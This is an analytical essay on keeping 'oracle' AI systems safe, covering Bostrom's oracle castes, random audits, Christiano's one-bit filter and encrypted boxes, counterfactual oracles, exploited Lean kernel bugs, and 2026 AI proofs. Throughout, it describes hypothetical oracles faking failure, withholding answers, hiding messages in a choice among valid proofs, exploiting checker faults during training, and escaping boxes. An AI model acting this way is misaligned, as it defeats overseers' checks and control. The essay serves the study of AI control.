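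In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes random checking as a "bulk discount" on answers that would take a lot of work to verify one by one. He adds that the discount doesn't apply to answers nobody can verify. A deceptive oracle might tell the truth only where it believes its answers can be checked.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 16* wanted to audit the oracle's computation as well as its answers. The oracle would have to hand over randomly chosen parts of a record of its computation, without knowing in advance which parts people would request. Forging the record would take extra work that the auditors could detect. Another commenter asked what would stop the oracle from faking failure on hard questions until people gave it more computing power than it needed. The proposer replied that even a failed run must produce a valid record, and that people should permanently shut down an oracle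 whose record was invalid. The other commenter also suspected that deception would get harder to spot as legitimate computations grew more complex, and the proposer accepted that this was an open question. Random sampling can also miss a short deception. If auditors inspect 1% of the steps and a deception occupies ten of them, they will miss all ten about 90% of the time.

Formal proofs make sampling unnecessary. A proof checker can check all million of them, so it checks the one bad proof as thoroughly as the rest. The remaining risk is that the checker makes a mistake on that proof.

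### What Bostrom thought an oracle would gain

Bostrom divides AI into four "castes", which he calls oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. On the first page of the chapter, he describes a mathematics oracle that would accept only questions in a formal language and could instantly solve almost any problem that the world's mathematicians could solve by working together for a century. He regards it as a stepping stone to a superintelligence with general ability, then sets it aside. For the rest of the chapter, "oracle" means a system that can answer questions about anything, so most of his arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a mathematics oracle.

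Bostrom expects an oracle's goals to be comparatively simple. It should give truthful, non-manipulative answers and otherwise affect the world as little as possible. Its builders might tell it to work from a stored copy of the Internet and to stop after a fixed number of computational steps. But he warns that an oracle that wanted the highest possible accuracy over all future questions would have a reason to manipulate people into asking easy ones. He suggests giving it the goal of answering a single question, already in its memory when it starts, and then shutting down. To ask another, people would reset the machine and load the new question.

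Simple goals can also lose their meaning when the system learns more. Its builders would define "impact" and "permitted resources" in terms of physical objects as they understand them. Early chemists believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, and a goal that mentioned phlogiston would have become meaningless when chemists gave up the theory. A very capable oracle might discover that some of today's concepts are equally mistaken. Restricting the oracle to mathematics removes part of this problem, because no discovery in physics can change whether a string of symbols is a valid proof, but a rule about which computers it may use would still depend on its builders' understanding of physical objects.

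An oracle is also the easiest caste to put in a box, since it needs no contact with the world beyond a channel for questions and answers. People could run several oracles with slightly different code and information, prevent them from communicating, and look at an answer only if they all gave it. Because a question has many possible false answers but only one true one, oracles that can't coordinate are most likely to agree on the truth. In a note, Bostrom concedes that this fails if all the oracles go wrong in the same way, for example because their builders gave them the same faulty definition of a good answer.

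All of these measures try to make an oracle trustworthy. Bostrom also considers how people might use an oracle they distrust, with mathematics as his model case. They could ask it to prove or disprove a proposition, then check the proof mechanically.

He then extends the idea to questions with no such procedure. People could show an untrusted oracle a proposed design for a safe AI and ask it to point out any serious flaw in twenty words or less. Some flaws are hard to find but obvious once pointed out, so a short hint could be valuable even from a hostile source. Bostrom advises against asking many such questions, because every reply gives the oracle a chance to influence its readers. A formal proof doesn't carry this risk in the same way, because it can be checked without anyone reading it, while a hint is useful only if someone reads it and thinks about it.

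### Who controls the oracle

Bostrom's comparison of the castes, much condensed, runs as follows.

| Caste | Safeguards that apply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Boxes, limited goals and checks on answers | Gives great power to its operator |
| Genie | Limited goals, and boxes only in part | Gives the same power, and must understand what its user intends |
| Sovereign | Neither boxes nor limited goals | Its builders have to get it right the first time |
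| Tool | Boxes, depending on the design | A powerful search may find dangerous solutions or methods |

If safeguards against the machine were all that mattered, an oracle would be safer than a genie and a genie safer than a sovereign. But an oracle that works as intended still gives power to whoever asks the questions, and Bostrom thinks it might give one group enough to dominate the world. The builders could program it to take questions only from a designated authority, though somebody might corrupt or blackmail that authority. The builders could also have it refuse to answer a question if it expected the answer to lead to a catastrophe.

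A sovereign could avoid the problem, because its builders could design it to favour nobody and to resist any later attempt to take it over. They might even tell it to do whatever is fairest, without knowing beforehand what that would be. Bostrom compares their position to the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. Rival groups might find it easier to agree on such a machine than on who should own an oracle.

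Bostrom also has a reservation about limited goals in general. An AI whose main goal is to answer correctly, or to have little effect on the world, ranks possible futures differently from the people who built it. Its builders could keep this difference harmless if they were careful enough, but he wonders whether it is wise to create one.

He also thinks the castes are less distinct than they look. A genie that receives only questions behaves like an oracle. An oracle can stand in for a genie by printing instructions for people to follow, or even a genie's source code. A genie's "stop" command would work only in mild failures, so it makes a genie less of an improvement in safety over a sovereign than it seems. If carrying out the previous command had become the genie's final goal, it would ignore the command to stop.

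Bostrom concludes that only further research can settle which type of AI is safest. He finds the oracle's appeal obvious, doubts that a genie is a good compromise, and suspects that t ​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​ool AIs may only seem safe.

A mathematics oracle would concentrate less power than the one Bostrom has in mind, since nobody could ask it how to win an election. It would also lose one of his safeguards, the oracle's ability to refuse dangerous questions. Refusing them requires foreseeing what people will do with the answers, and therefore knowing about people. A purely mathematical system is supposed to lack that knowledge, which makes it bad at manipulation but also unable to recognize that a theorem is dangerous.

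### Disagreements in the reading group

The online group that Katja Grace led discussed the chapter over two weeks at the end of 2014, and several participants considered who would control an oracle. In *Superintelligence 15*, the science writer Clay Farris Naff asked readers to imagine an aggressive narcissist in charge of one. He argued that such people are common and are restrained mostly by institutions. He concluded that an AI able to refuse a genocidal command might be preferable to an oracle that merely looked safe. Another participant compared the situation to a nuclear launch that requires several keys, but doubted whether the key holders could trust one another. A capable AI might also play them off against each other.

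Grace was more interested in oversight. She suggested placing AIs on two scales, one for how far a system pursues goals and the other for how much say people continue to have in what it does. Oversight is slow and requires somebody to be available. She also doubted that it would catch the worst mistakes. A genie might describe a plan before carrying it out, but misunderstand what its user cares about. It has to summarize an enormous future in a short conversation, and it will know to mention the detail that makes that future worthless only if it already suspects that the detail might matter.

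Her objection applies to an oracle that proposes plans, but not to one that proves theorems. A proof checker verifies every step rather than relying on a summary, and a person has already written down the statement to be proved.

Another participant didn't see how an AI could scheme in secret, arguing that its owner would have every reason to account for its computations and that verifying something is generally easier than devising it. A programmer replied that he couldn't even work out why his e-book reader froze. Verifying is easier for proofs because logicians have defined exactly what counts as a valid one, but nobody has a comparable definition of scheming that a monitoring program could test for.

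In the following week's discussion, one defender of oracles complained that critics had attacked a weak version of the proposal. He agreed that an oracle has goals, but argued that it is safe because its builders limit its energy, hardware and access to the world until it is too weak to do harm. A second participant added that people close to MIRI treated every proposal as a claim of perfect safety, whereas engineers normally reduce a risk through a series of imperfect measures. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises using several measures but working on each as if it had to be sufficient alone, because a combination of flawed measures can still fail, just as water still escapes from a leaky bucket inside another leaky bucket.

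The best reply to the defenders concerned questions that have no straightforward answer. An oracle has to choose what to say about them, and if its choice has large effects, the oracle is "moonlighting as a sovereign". This is a serious problem for advice about economic policy. The oracle has much less choice when the question is formal, because the statement either has a proof from the axioms or doesn't. But an oracle that finds one proof can usually find others, and it still chooses which one to print.

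### What a proof check establishes

A proof check establishes only that the steps are valid. But if the checker works, the theorem follows from the axioms even if the prover is malicious, so the value of the check depends on how reliable checkers are in practice.

The best-known checker in recent AI work is part of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write formal proofs that a computer checks. Lean's developers reported more than 250,000 installations in a 2026 presentation. Lean is based on a theory of types rather than ZF, but the principle is the same. Much of the software helps people write proofs, for instance by finding useful lemmas or filling in routine steps. It then produces a complete proof in a very basic language and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects it. If the rest of the software makes a mistake, the kernel should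 reject the result. Users can therefore rely on the whole system while trusting only the kernel.

A soundness bug is a fault that lets the kernel accept a false statement. One such bug is enough to make all the kernel's results unreliable. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone who can get the kernel to accept a contradiction can get it to accept any theorem.

Developers can reduce the risk by testing the kernel, rewriting it independently, or proving it correct. Testing is the weakest method, since soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur where the programmer didn't think an error was possible. *Lean4Lean* (2024) combined the other two, describing a second kernel written in Lean itself and a proof that parts of it are correct. The work uncovered one soundness bug, which is some evidence that the method is useful and that earlier testing had not been enough.

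By June 2026 the developers' presentation listed four kernels in three programming languages, along with a website where anyone could submit another. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one of them has a bug. This applies Bostrom's scheme of comparing several oracles to proof checkers. The scheme suits checkers better than oracles because a kernel has no goals of its own and programmers can definitively resolve a disagreement between two kernels.

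### Lean's kernel in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people found two soundness bugs in Lean's main kernel within days of each other. Lean's release note of 22 July credits Patrick Hulin with finding the earlier one, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the bug did not affect the stricter procedure that Lean recommends for suspect proofs.

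The other bug was more serious, because it did affect the stricter procedure. It came to light through the Collatz conjecture, according to which every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the developers' account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture that had no marked gaps but depended on a fault in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the fault to a small example and reported it, and the developers published a fix within about an hour. The fault was an error in the program, not in the theory behind Lean.

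An independent kernel called nanoda did not have this bug, so a user who ran both would have got conflicting results. But nanoda had recently had an unrelated bug. According to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026, Kumar demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both bugs. The developers advised anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs to update both programs, and promised to invest in more independent checkers. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reported that a nonsensical proof had passed because of a fault outside the kernel.

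How worrying this is depends on who wrote the proof. Lean's guidance on validating proofs distinguishes an honest attempt, which may contain mistakes, from a possibly malicious one that tries to mislead. The kernel is extremely reliable for an honest mathematician, because an ordinary mistake would get through only if it happened to trigger a rare fault in the kernel, whereas a malicious author can search for such a fault. The audit of a thousand answers has the same weakness, because a low rate of accidental error gives little protection against someone who chooses the errors.

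An oracle that people distrust belongs in the malicious category, and a prover may belong there too, even if nobody would call it hostile. If a model finds a fault in the checker by chance even once during reinforcement learning, training will make that kind of attempt more likely. Scores would then rise, which would look to developers just like progress in mathematics.

The stricter procedure is designed for such cases. In an earlier version of Lean's guidance, a program called comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer. It exports the result as data, then runs the kernel on that data outside the sandbox and confirms that the theorem matches the one in a separate, trusted file. According to the guidance, the result means something only if the trusted statement is correct and the sandbox is secure. The sandbox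 is itself a small box, and it would be unnecessary if the oracle could print only raw proof data, with no code for anyone to run. Such an oracle would not have prevented the Collatz "disproof", because the fault there could survive the export.

More kernels would help, since a false proof would have to fool all of them. Kumar's demonstration shows that this is possible with two, and a system far better than any human at finding bugs might manage it with five. But defenders can also use AI to find bugs, as Hulin and Trail of Bits did. A kernel is small enough that its developers could eventually hope to prove all of it correct, which nobody can hope to do for a large neural network.

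A false proof also differs from bad advice because people can recheck it. The proof file doesn't change, so when somebody repairs a kernel or writes a better one, anyone can run every old proof through it. In pure mathematics, accepting a false proof might lead to a few months of misdirected work. But if engineers had already relied on the proof to approve a reactor's control software, the repaired kernel could come too late to prevent an accident.

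## Revealing only whether a proof was found

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) argued that even when a proof checker screens an oracle's output, the oracle's choice among valid proofs remains a danger. He imagined a system far more intelligent than all human scientists combined and bent on destroying civilisation, which he called a genie in a bottle. All its messages pass through a filter, which its owner can program to do anything with them.

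Suppose the owner wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2010. The obvious filter releases a message only if it is a valid proof. Christiano objected that a valid proof could also contain a hidden threat, or something else that would lead its readers to give the system more influence. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also do other things when run.

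### Choosing among correct answers

Even the three-line proof that one plus one is two leaves some choice, because its first two lines can come in either order. A proof that begins with ten lemmas that don't depend on each other can list them in 3,628,800 orders, so choosing an order amounts to nearly 22 free yes-or-no choices. A long proof also allows a choice of method, detours and names, and a checker accepts every version.

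The commenter jimrandomh pointed out that the checker already keeps out false information, so the remaining danger is that the system will give a correct answer but choose everything else about it to harm its users. Christiano had noted in an earlier post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), that only a problem with exactly one solution avoids this completely.

To fix this, he proposed that the filter withhold the proof and report only whether it was valid. The system could still convey information through the timing of its reply, so the filter would accept messages for a fixed period, for example ten minutes, and always report when the time was up. The system would then control at most one bit of information, and people could think through both possible reports beforehand.

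A "yes" from this filter is more trustworthy than a "yes" from an oracle, because the filter has checked a proof. But people may also want to read the proof, and if they asked for a program that fits some data, they need the program.

### Recovering a solution from yes-or-no answers

Computer scientists have a standard method for recovering a whole solution from such reports. Take three unknowns, x, y and z, each of which is either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and this formula:

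(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)

A solution is a choice of values that makes all three brackets true. For each question, the system privately sends the filter a solution that meets the stated condition, if it can find one.

| Question | Report | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution? | Yes | Continue |
| Is there one with x = 0? | Yes | Keep x = 0 |
| Is there one with x = 0 and y = 0? | No | Set y = 1 |
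| Is there one with x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0? | No | Set z = 1 |

The third report is "no" because the first bracket is false when x and y are both 0. The fourth is "no" because the last bracket requires z = 1 when y = 1. The result is x = 0, y = 1, z = 1, which anyone can confirm by substitution. The formula has a second solution, x = 1, y = 1, z = 1, but people see the first because the questions tried 0 before 1.

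A proof is a string of binary digits, so the same method applies. People first ask for a proof one digit long, then two digits, and so on until the filter reports success. They then ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0, which settles the first digit, and find the remaining digits the same way. A proof of n digits takes about 2n questions, n for the length and n for the contents. The toy proof that one plus one is two has 248 digits, so it would take about 500 questions.

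If the system answers honestly, people get the shortest proof it could find or, if several are equally short, the first of those in numerical order. The result depends on the system's ability but not its preferences, though it can still be harmful. Christiano gave the example of a search for a cancer cure in which almost everything that cures cancer also wipes out humanity, so an answer nobody had picked would still be lethal.

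Two questions per digit is far too many for a very long proof. For a trillion digits, at ten minutes a question, the process would last some 38 million years. Christiano described a cleverer method that needs only about 80 questions, or a little over half a day:

1. Find the length by repeated halving. People ask whether the system can find a proof of at most half a trillion digits, then halve the remaining range again, and so on. About 40 questions are enough, because 2^40 is roughly a trillion.
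2. Add random conditions that about half of all strings meet, such as "the digits in these positions add up to an even number". If there are N proofs, k conditions leave about N / 2^k of them. With a thousand proofs, for example, ten conditions leave about one. The right value of k is at most the number of digits in the proof, so another 40 halvings will find it.
3. Let the filter release one whole message, which must be a valid proof that meets all the conditions.

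Jimrandomh objected that so few one-bit reports cannot single out one proof among so many. Christiano agreed that they could not identify the first proof in numerical order, but said they could leave a random proof as the only message able to pass. The last message then supplies the trillion digits. Random conditions sometimes leave two proofs or none, but he said a more careful version makes the chance of error negligible.

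### Why a "no" proves nothing

The filter reports "yes" only after verifying a solution. A "no" means that the filter received no valid solution. The system may have failed to find one, or it may have found one and withheld it.

In the small formula, if the system withholds its solution at the second question, people will conclude that x must be 1 and end up with x = 1, y = 1, z = 1. This solution is correct and passes every test, but now the system has chosen it. In a search with hundreds of questions, every withheld "yes" would give the system back some of the freedom that the filter was supposed to remove.

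The shorter method depends even more on the system failing only when it can't find a proof. If it pretends to fail while people are adding random conditions, they will settle on too few. Many proofs could then meet the conditions, and the system would choose among them to send a message a trillion digits long.

People can check a "no" themselves when the problem is small, since three unknowns have only eight combinations of values. With 300 unknowns there are about 10^90, and, as one commenter pointed out, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that a formula has no solution. Another commenter, Oscar Cunningham, suggested asking for a proof of the theorem and a proof that no shorter one exists. The filter would check both and release only the first. This would make the other questions unnecessary, but Christiano doubted that the second proof was obtainable. He thought a hundred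 smart people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a century, but he didn't think they could show that their proof was the shortest. In principle, trying every shorter string would show whether a shorter proof exists. A third commenter put the practical limit at around 2^70 candidates, which covers strings of fewer than nine characters.

Christiano therefore relied on reward and punishment. Each question would go to a fresh copy of the system. After a "yes", the owner would release that copy into a world from which it could not affect ours, and after a "no", the owner would destroy it. In his more realistic version, the system's main goal is for people to press a reward button before they press a punishment button. It cannot fake a "yes", because the filter requires a solution, and a false "no" would defeat its main goal.

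Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, asked what the elaborate questioning added, since if the incentives made the system honest, people could ask in plain English for the shortest proof it could find. Christiano replied that punishing a lie normally requires detecting it. Under his scheme, people punish every failure, so they never have to work out whether the system could have succeeded. A system asked for a one-digit proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore punished whatever it does. Christiano was right that this is a real simplification, since the system no longer has to value honesty and only has to prefer one report to the other.

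That preference would have to outweigh all the system's other preferences. Yudkowsky, Nesov and others rejected this assumption because systems that cared about later consequences might coordinate to withhold answers, even if people questioned them separately. Christiano defended the scheme at length in the comments, then added a note to the post conceding that his argument needed a proof of what a rational agent would do, which nobody knew how to give. A second note read, "This scheme doesn't work at all." In a later reply to Wei Dai, he added that he had not defined the original problem precisely enough.

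Jimrandomh said the argument was valid but that the problem was its assumptions. If a system puts avoiding punishment before everything else, no later benefit can make up for being punished. But somebody has to build a system with that preference and keep the preference intact while the system improves itself. One commenter thought this might be the hardest part of making any AI safe. Christiano expected it to be much easier for a simple goal about buttons than for human values. Yudkowsky answered that what people could do once they could write down stable goals was a different topic from boxing. The need for stable goals is a serious difficulty for the scheme, because a box is most useful to people who cannot control a system's goals.

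Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 give Christiano's assumption only limited support. They measured a tendency to seek reward, which is roughly the motive he needed, but it was far weaker than a preference that no other consideration can outweigh.

### Running the oracle under encryption

The filter controls what the system sends, but a running computer also gives off heat and radiation, which a very capable system might use to get around the filter. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes addressing this with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without the decryption key and produces an encrypted result.

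A toy version with a very small secret key, 101, shows how this is possible. To encrypt a bit, the key's owner picks a small number, odd for 1 and even for 0, and adds a random multiple of 101. The bit 1 might become 3 + 7 × 101 = 710, and the bit 0 might become 2 + 4 × 101 = 406. A computer without the key can multiply these to get 288,260. The owner divides that by 101 and gets a remainder of 6, which is even, so the result is 0. This is correct, since 1 × 0 = 0. Addition works the same way, and any program with a fixed number of steps can be broken down into additions and multiplications of bits. However, the small numbers grow with each operation, and decryption fails when they become too large compared with the key. A practical scheme has to keep shrinking them, which takes a lot of extra computation.

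Christiano proposed encrypting the whole AI and running it well away from the key. The checker would also work on encrypted data, and people would decrypt only its verdict or an answer that had passed. The guarantee is a proof by contradiction. If the AI's calculations affected the outside world in a way that an ordinary computation could detect, somebody could use that effect to tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption.

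The guarantee is therefore only as good as the encryption. Craig Gentry had recently shown that a fully homomorphic scheme exists if a certain problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, is too hard to solve in practice. That assumption is less safe when used to confine a powerful AI, and a cryptographer quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) allowed that AI might undermine all such hard problems. Christiano acknowledged that physical traces of the key could also leak when people use it to decrypt something.

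The method is also very slow. *FHE can't save us* (2024), a forum post arguing that the idea is impractical, estimates that encrypted computation takes between a thousand and a million times as long as ordinary computation. At that rate, a calculation that normally takes a day would take between three and 2,700 years. The estimate is rough, and the post's own example, a multiplication that takes nine seconds with encryption and nanoseconds without it, implies a factor of billions. The post also assumes that developers would encrypt the AI's training. Encrypting only the finished system would take much less computation, but the system would already have run unprotected during training.

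Christiano later wrote that his post on encryption had held up surprisingly well, unlike the questioning scheme. The two proposals addressed different problems. Encryption would limit the system's influence to the answers people choose to decrypt, but it would not make a "no" any more trustworthy.

### Oracles with less to gain

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to remove the incentive to manipulate people by changing when an oracle receives its reward. Their counterfactual oracle occasionally, and at random, has its answer hidden from everyone and scored by an automatic system:

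reward = I × (score for accuracy), where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it

An oracle whose only goal is this reward gains nothing from influencing readers, because it earns the reward only when nobody reads its answer. In a small experiment, a neural network trained this way learned to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Its error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because publication changed the profits. Mathematics avoids that problem, since a theorem remains true whether or not anyone reads the proof. The oracle would also have no reason to choose between valid proofs based on their effect on people. But like Christiano's scheme, this one fails if the oracle has goals besides its reward.

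Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe, and it tries to maximize only the reward for its next answer. They warn against getting a ten-bit answer by asking two such oracles for five bits each, because two answers that are harmless separately might be dangerous together. They consider it safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second. Christiano's method assembles a proof from hundreds of one-bit reports, and people can verify only the "yes" reports.

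## The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle and the value of proofs

Christiano's filter gives people one bit, which they can trust only if it is a "yes". In a dialogue on Arbital by Yudkowsky et al., Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob objects to each version she proposes. The dialogue ends with almost the same machine as Christiano's, and one of the two characters asks what anyone would do with it. Bob mentions the mathematics "we do at MIRI", so the dialogue can't be older than January 2013, when the institute took that name. The dialogue is unfinished. Partway through, a note reads "finish the conversation", and most of what follows is short lines in lower case.

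### What each restriction costs

Bob begins by asking whether a safer AI is worth having if it can do less. An AI that could act in the world and build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other superintelligent AIs, at least for a time. The dialogue calls this a pivotal achievement, though the more usual term is a pivotal act, meaning a use of AI large enough to end the danger from other, unsafe AI systems. Bob doesn't see how an oracle could do this unless people asked it to design a genie, and such an oracle would be no easier to build safely than the genie. He would not accept a lower chance of ending the danger in exchange for an oracle that was only 0.01% safer than a genie, or 99.9% as difficult to build.

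Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a genie has a 10% chance of working as intended, and that a working genie would end the danger nine times out of ten. Building it then gives a 9% chance of success. If a working oracle would end the danger only one time in twenty, even an oracle that was certain to work would give a 5% chance. But this calculation ignores the harm a failure could do. A genie that goes wrong might kill everyone, while an oracle that goes wrong in a sealed room might do nothing, and its builders could try again. This difference matters unless somebody else's unsafe AI will arrive before they can.

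Alice thinks the difference is important, so she puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for answers. Bob replies that people cannot foresee everything a much more intelligent system might try with its equipment. She adds three layers of simulation and tells the AI nothing about its hardware. He says it could manipulate the person who reads the answers, so she withholds information about people too. He thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. She limits the answer to a few bits and controls when it arrives.

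Bob then asks what anyone could do with so few bits. Alice suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Few bits would be more valuable, but nobody can check the answer, and Bob argues that an AI with the wrong goals could coordinate with future AIs and use every answer to steer the world towards a hostile AI. Alice therefore switches to a bit that people can verify. In her final design, the AI outputs proofs in ZF of theorems that people chose beforehand. A verifier checks the proofs and outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it.

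| Restriction | What the AI loses | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| It only answers questions | Direct action | Protection from other AIs |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon | Robots and tools | Work that needs equipment |
| It runs in simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | Knowledge it could use against the equipment | Advice about that hardware |
| It has no information about people | Material for manipulation | Answers about medicine, politics or economics |
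| It sends a few bits at a controlled time | Room to persuade | Explanations, plans and designs |
| It can only prove theorems chosen in advance | Any choice about what to say | Every question without a formal statement |

The first and last losses appear more or less directly in the dialogue, and the others follow from the restrictions. Bob grants that the complete system "might actually work", but then calls it useless.

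### Bob's two reasons

Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable in ZF. Bob asks, "how is that going to save the world, exactly?" Nobody can name a theorem whose proof would be a pivotal act. Alice answers that the machine could advance mathematics by more than two centuries of human work, and Bob compares her to people who promote an exciting project as pivotal when it only adds to a big pool of contributions.

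Bob's other reason is that MIRI's researchers very rarely knew exactly which theorem they wanted to prove, and when they did, they seldom remained stuck on it for more than about a week. He estimates that if MIRI had owned the machine from the start, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would have gained only "a week or a month", because most of the work lay in thinking up the theorems.

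Alice mentions tiling agents, which illustrate the difficulty. A tiling agent is an AI design that can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve the next, like a repeating pattern of tiles. An obvious requirement is that the agent should prove that whatever its successor proves is true. Gödel's work rules this out, because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that everything proved by a successor with the same rules is true. Researchers therefore have to find a weaker kind of trust that an agent can establish and that is still worth having. Somebody has to propose a definition of that trust before a prover can test it.

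### Letting the system suggest theorems

Alice next suggests letting the machine propose the theorems too. This would solve Bob's second problem, but it would also remove the restriction that made the design safe. If people choose the statement, the machine controls one bit. If it can choose from a list of 1,024 statements that people have written, it controls ten bits. If it can write a statement of a thousand characters, it controls about 8,000 bits, even if nobody sees the proof.

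The checker would still guarantee that each theorem follows from the axioms, but not that the definitions were well chosen. Bob worries that the machine could offer an outline for a new AI, with a valid theorem about it, and hide "some deadly trick of decision theory" in the design. One of his examples is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks an agent for five dollars and promises a benefit worth 10^30 dollars in return. If the agent gives this promise a probability of 10^−20, the expected benefit is 10^10 dollars, so an agent that maximises expected utility will pay. A theorem that a certain design always maximises expected utility could be true, yet anyone who made a large enough promise could control an AI built to that design.

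Bob also lists blackmail and "probable environment hacking", in which somebody influences an AI by changing the kind of world it has reason to think it is in. Researchers who knew about such problems could look for them in a proposed framework. The danger comes from problems that only the machine knows about, and a machine able to do two centuries of mathematics would probably know of some.

People could reduce the risk by writing many candidate statements themselves and having the machine test each one. Suppose researchers write 200 definitions of a trustworthy successor and want to know whether each has three useful properties. The machine would answer 600 questions with one bit each, and it would write none of the questions. It could still withhold proofs selectively, but any definition that passed the tests would be one that people had thought of and could explain.

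This is also the best reply to Bob's estimate of a week or a month. He assumed that researchers would go on working as before and occasionally bring the machine a finished theorem. With proofs available on demand, they could write down half-formed ideas and discard most of them the same day. It is hard to say how much faster research would go, and the machine would not help with questions that nobody could formalise.

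### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of Alice's example that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he released 17 million lines of Lean but no ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians said that multiple proof checkers had verified every step. His attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. So for the first few days, most mathematicians had little more than the news that a valid proof existed, which is what Alice's verifier would have given them.

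That news was useful to mathematicians. The hypothesis determines how far the number of primes below a given limit can stray from a standard estimate. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that many published results assume it, so a proof establishes them all at once. A single 1 from a trustworthy verifier would have the same effect. But mathematicians had for decades expected the hypothesis to be true, and they wanted to know the reason. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof did not answer the question "why?" at all.

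People may still find the reason, because they have the file containing the proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* describes how the code soon shrank to 300,000 lines, and in one extreme version to 76,000, while leading mathematicians began to understand the argument. Alice's machine would have prevented this by hiding the proof.

Other proofs from 2026 show how much a one-bit design would discard. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. A week later, human researchers used its central technique to disprove another major conjecture, as The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) recounts. Only by reading OpenAI's solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems did Roman Sauer find in them a favourite trick of his and two papers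 that had used it, as he describes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

### A year of proofs

The Riemann result came at the end of six months in which AI solved famous problems faster than mathematicians could absorb the solutions. In August, OpenAI released ten results from its unreleased model Astra. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten would cost about $2,000 at the public price of another of its models. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

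On 6 October the company released more than 700 papers, covering 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give the main figures:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a full or partial result | 372, or about 9% |
| Full solutions among these | 63% |
| Special cases only | 27% |
| Counterexamples | 78, or 21% |
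| Average computing cost per result | very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

The release included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Earlier proofs had excluded misplaced zeros of Riemann's function only from a region that grew ever thinner, while the new one excluded them from a strip of fixed width. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had considered such a result "complete science fiction". In his October post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to which it is extremely hard to improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the proof uses a completely new construction.

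In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months by early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The ranking used the number of papers that mention each problem. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the previous decade, so the AI systems' success did not come simply from finding counterexamples.

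Alice was therefore right about how far a machine could advance mathematics, and Bob was right that this would not save the world. Nobody has shown that any of these hundreds of theorems protects people from unsafe AI. Yudkowsky, quoted in Understanding AI, saw the Riemann proof mainly as a warning. He called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the announcement to a private company revealing a million tons of enriched uranium. The article also considers the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Either way, the proof is evidence about the systems that can produce it. A boxed oracle would have given its owners the same evidence, a use that neither Alice nor Bob mentions.

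The year was a test of what proofs are worth, but not of Alice's safeguards, because the models that found the proofs were general systems trained on ordinary text, and people read what they wrote.

### Writing down the right statement

Alice's design depends on people stating each theorem correctly. Leech and colleagues noted that when OpenAI's October results came out, 42% had a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), an Economist report that appeared in Hindustan Times, put the number with Lean code at 127, or 34%.

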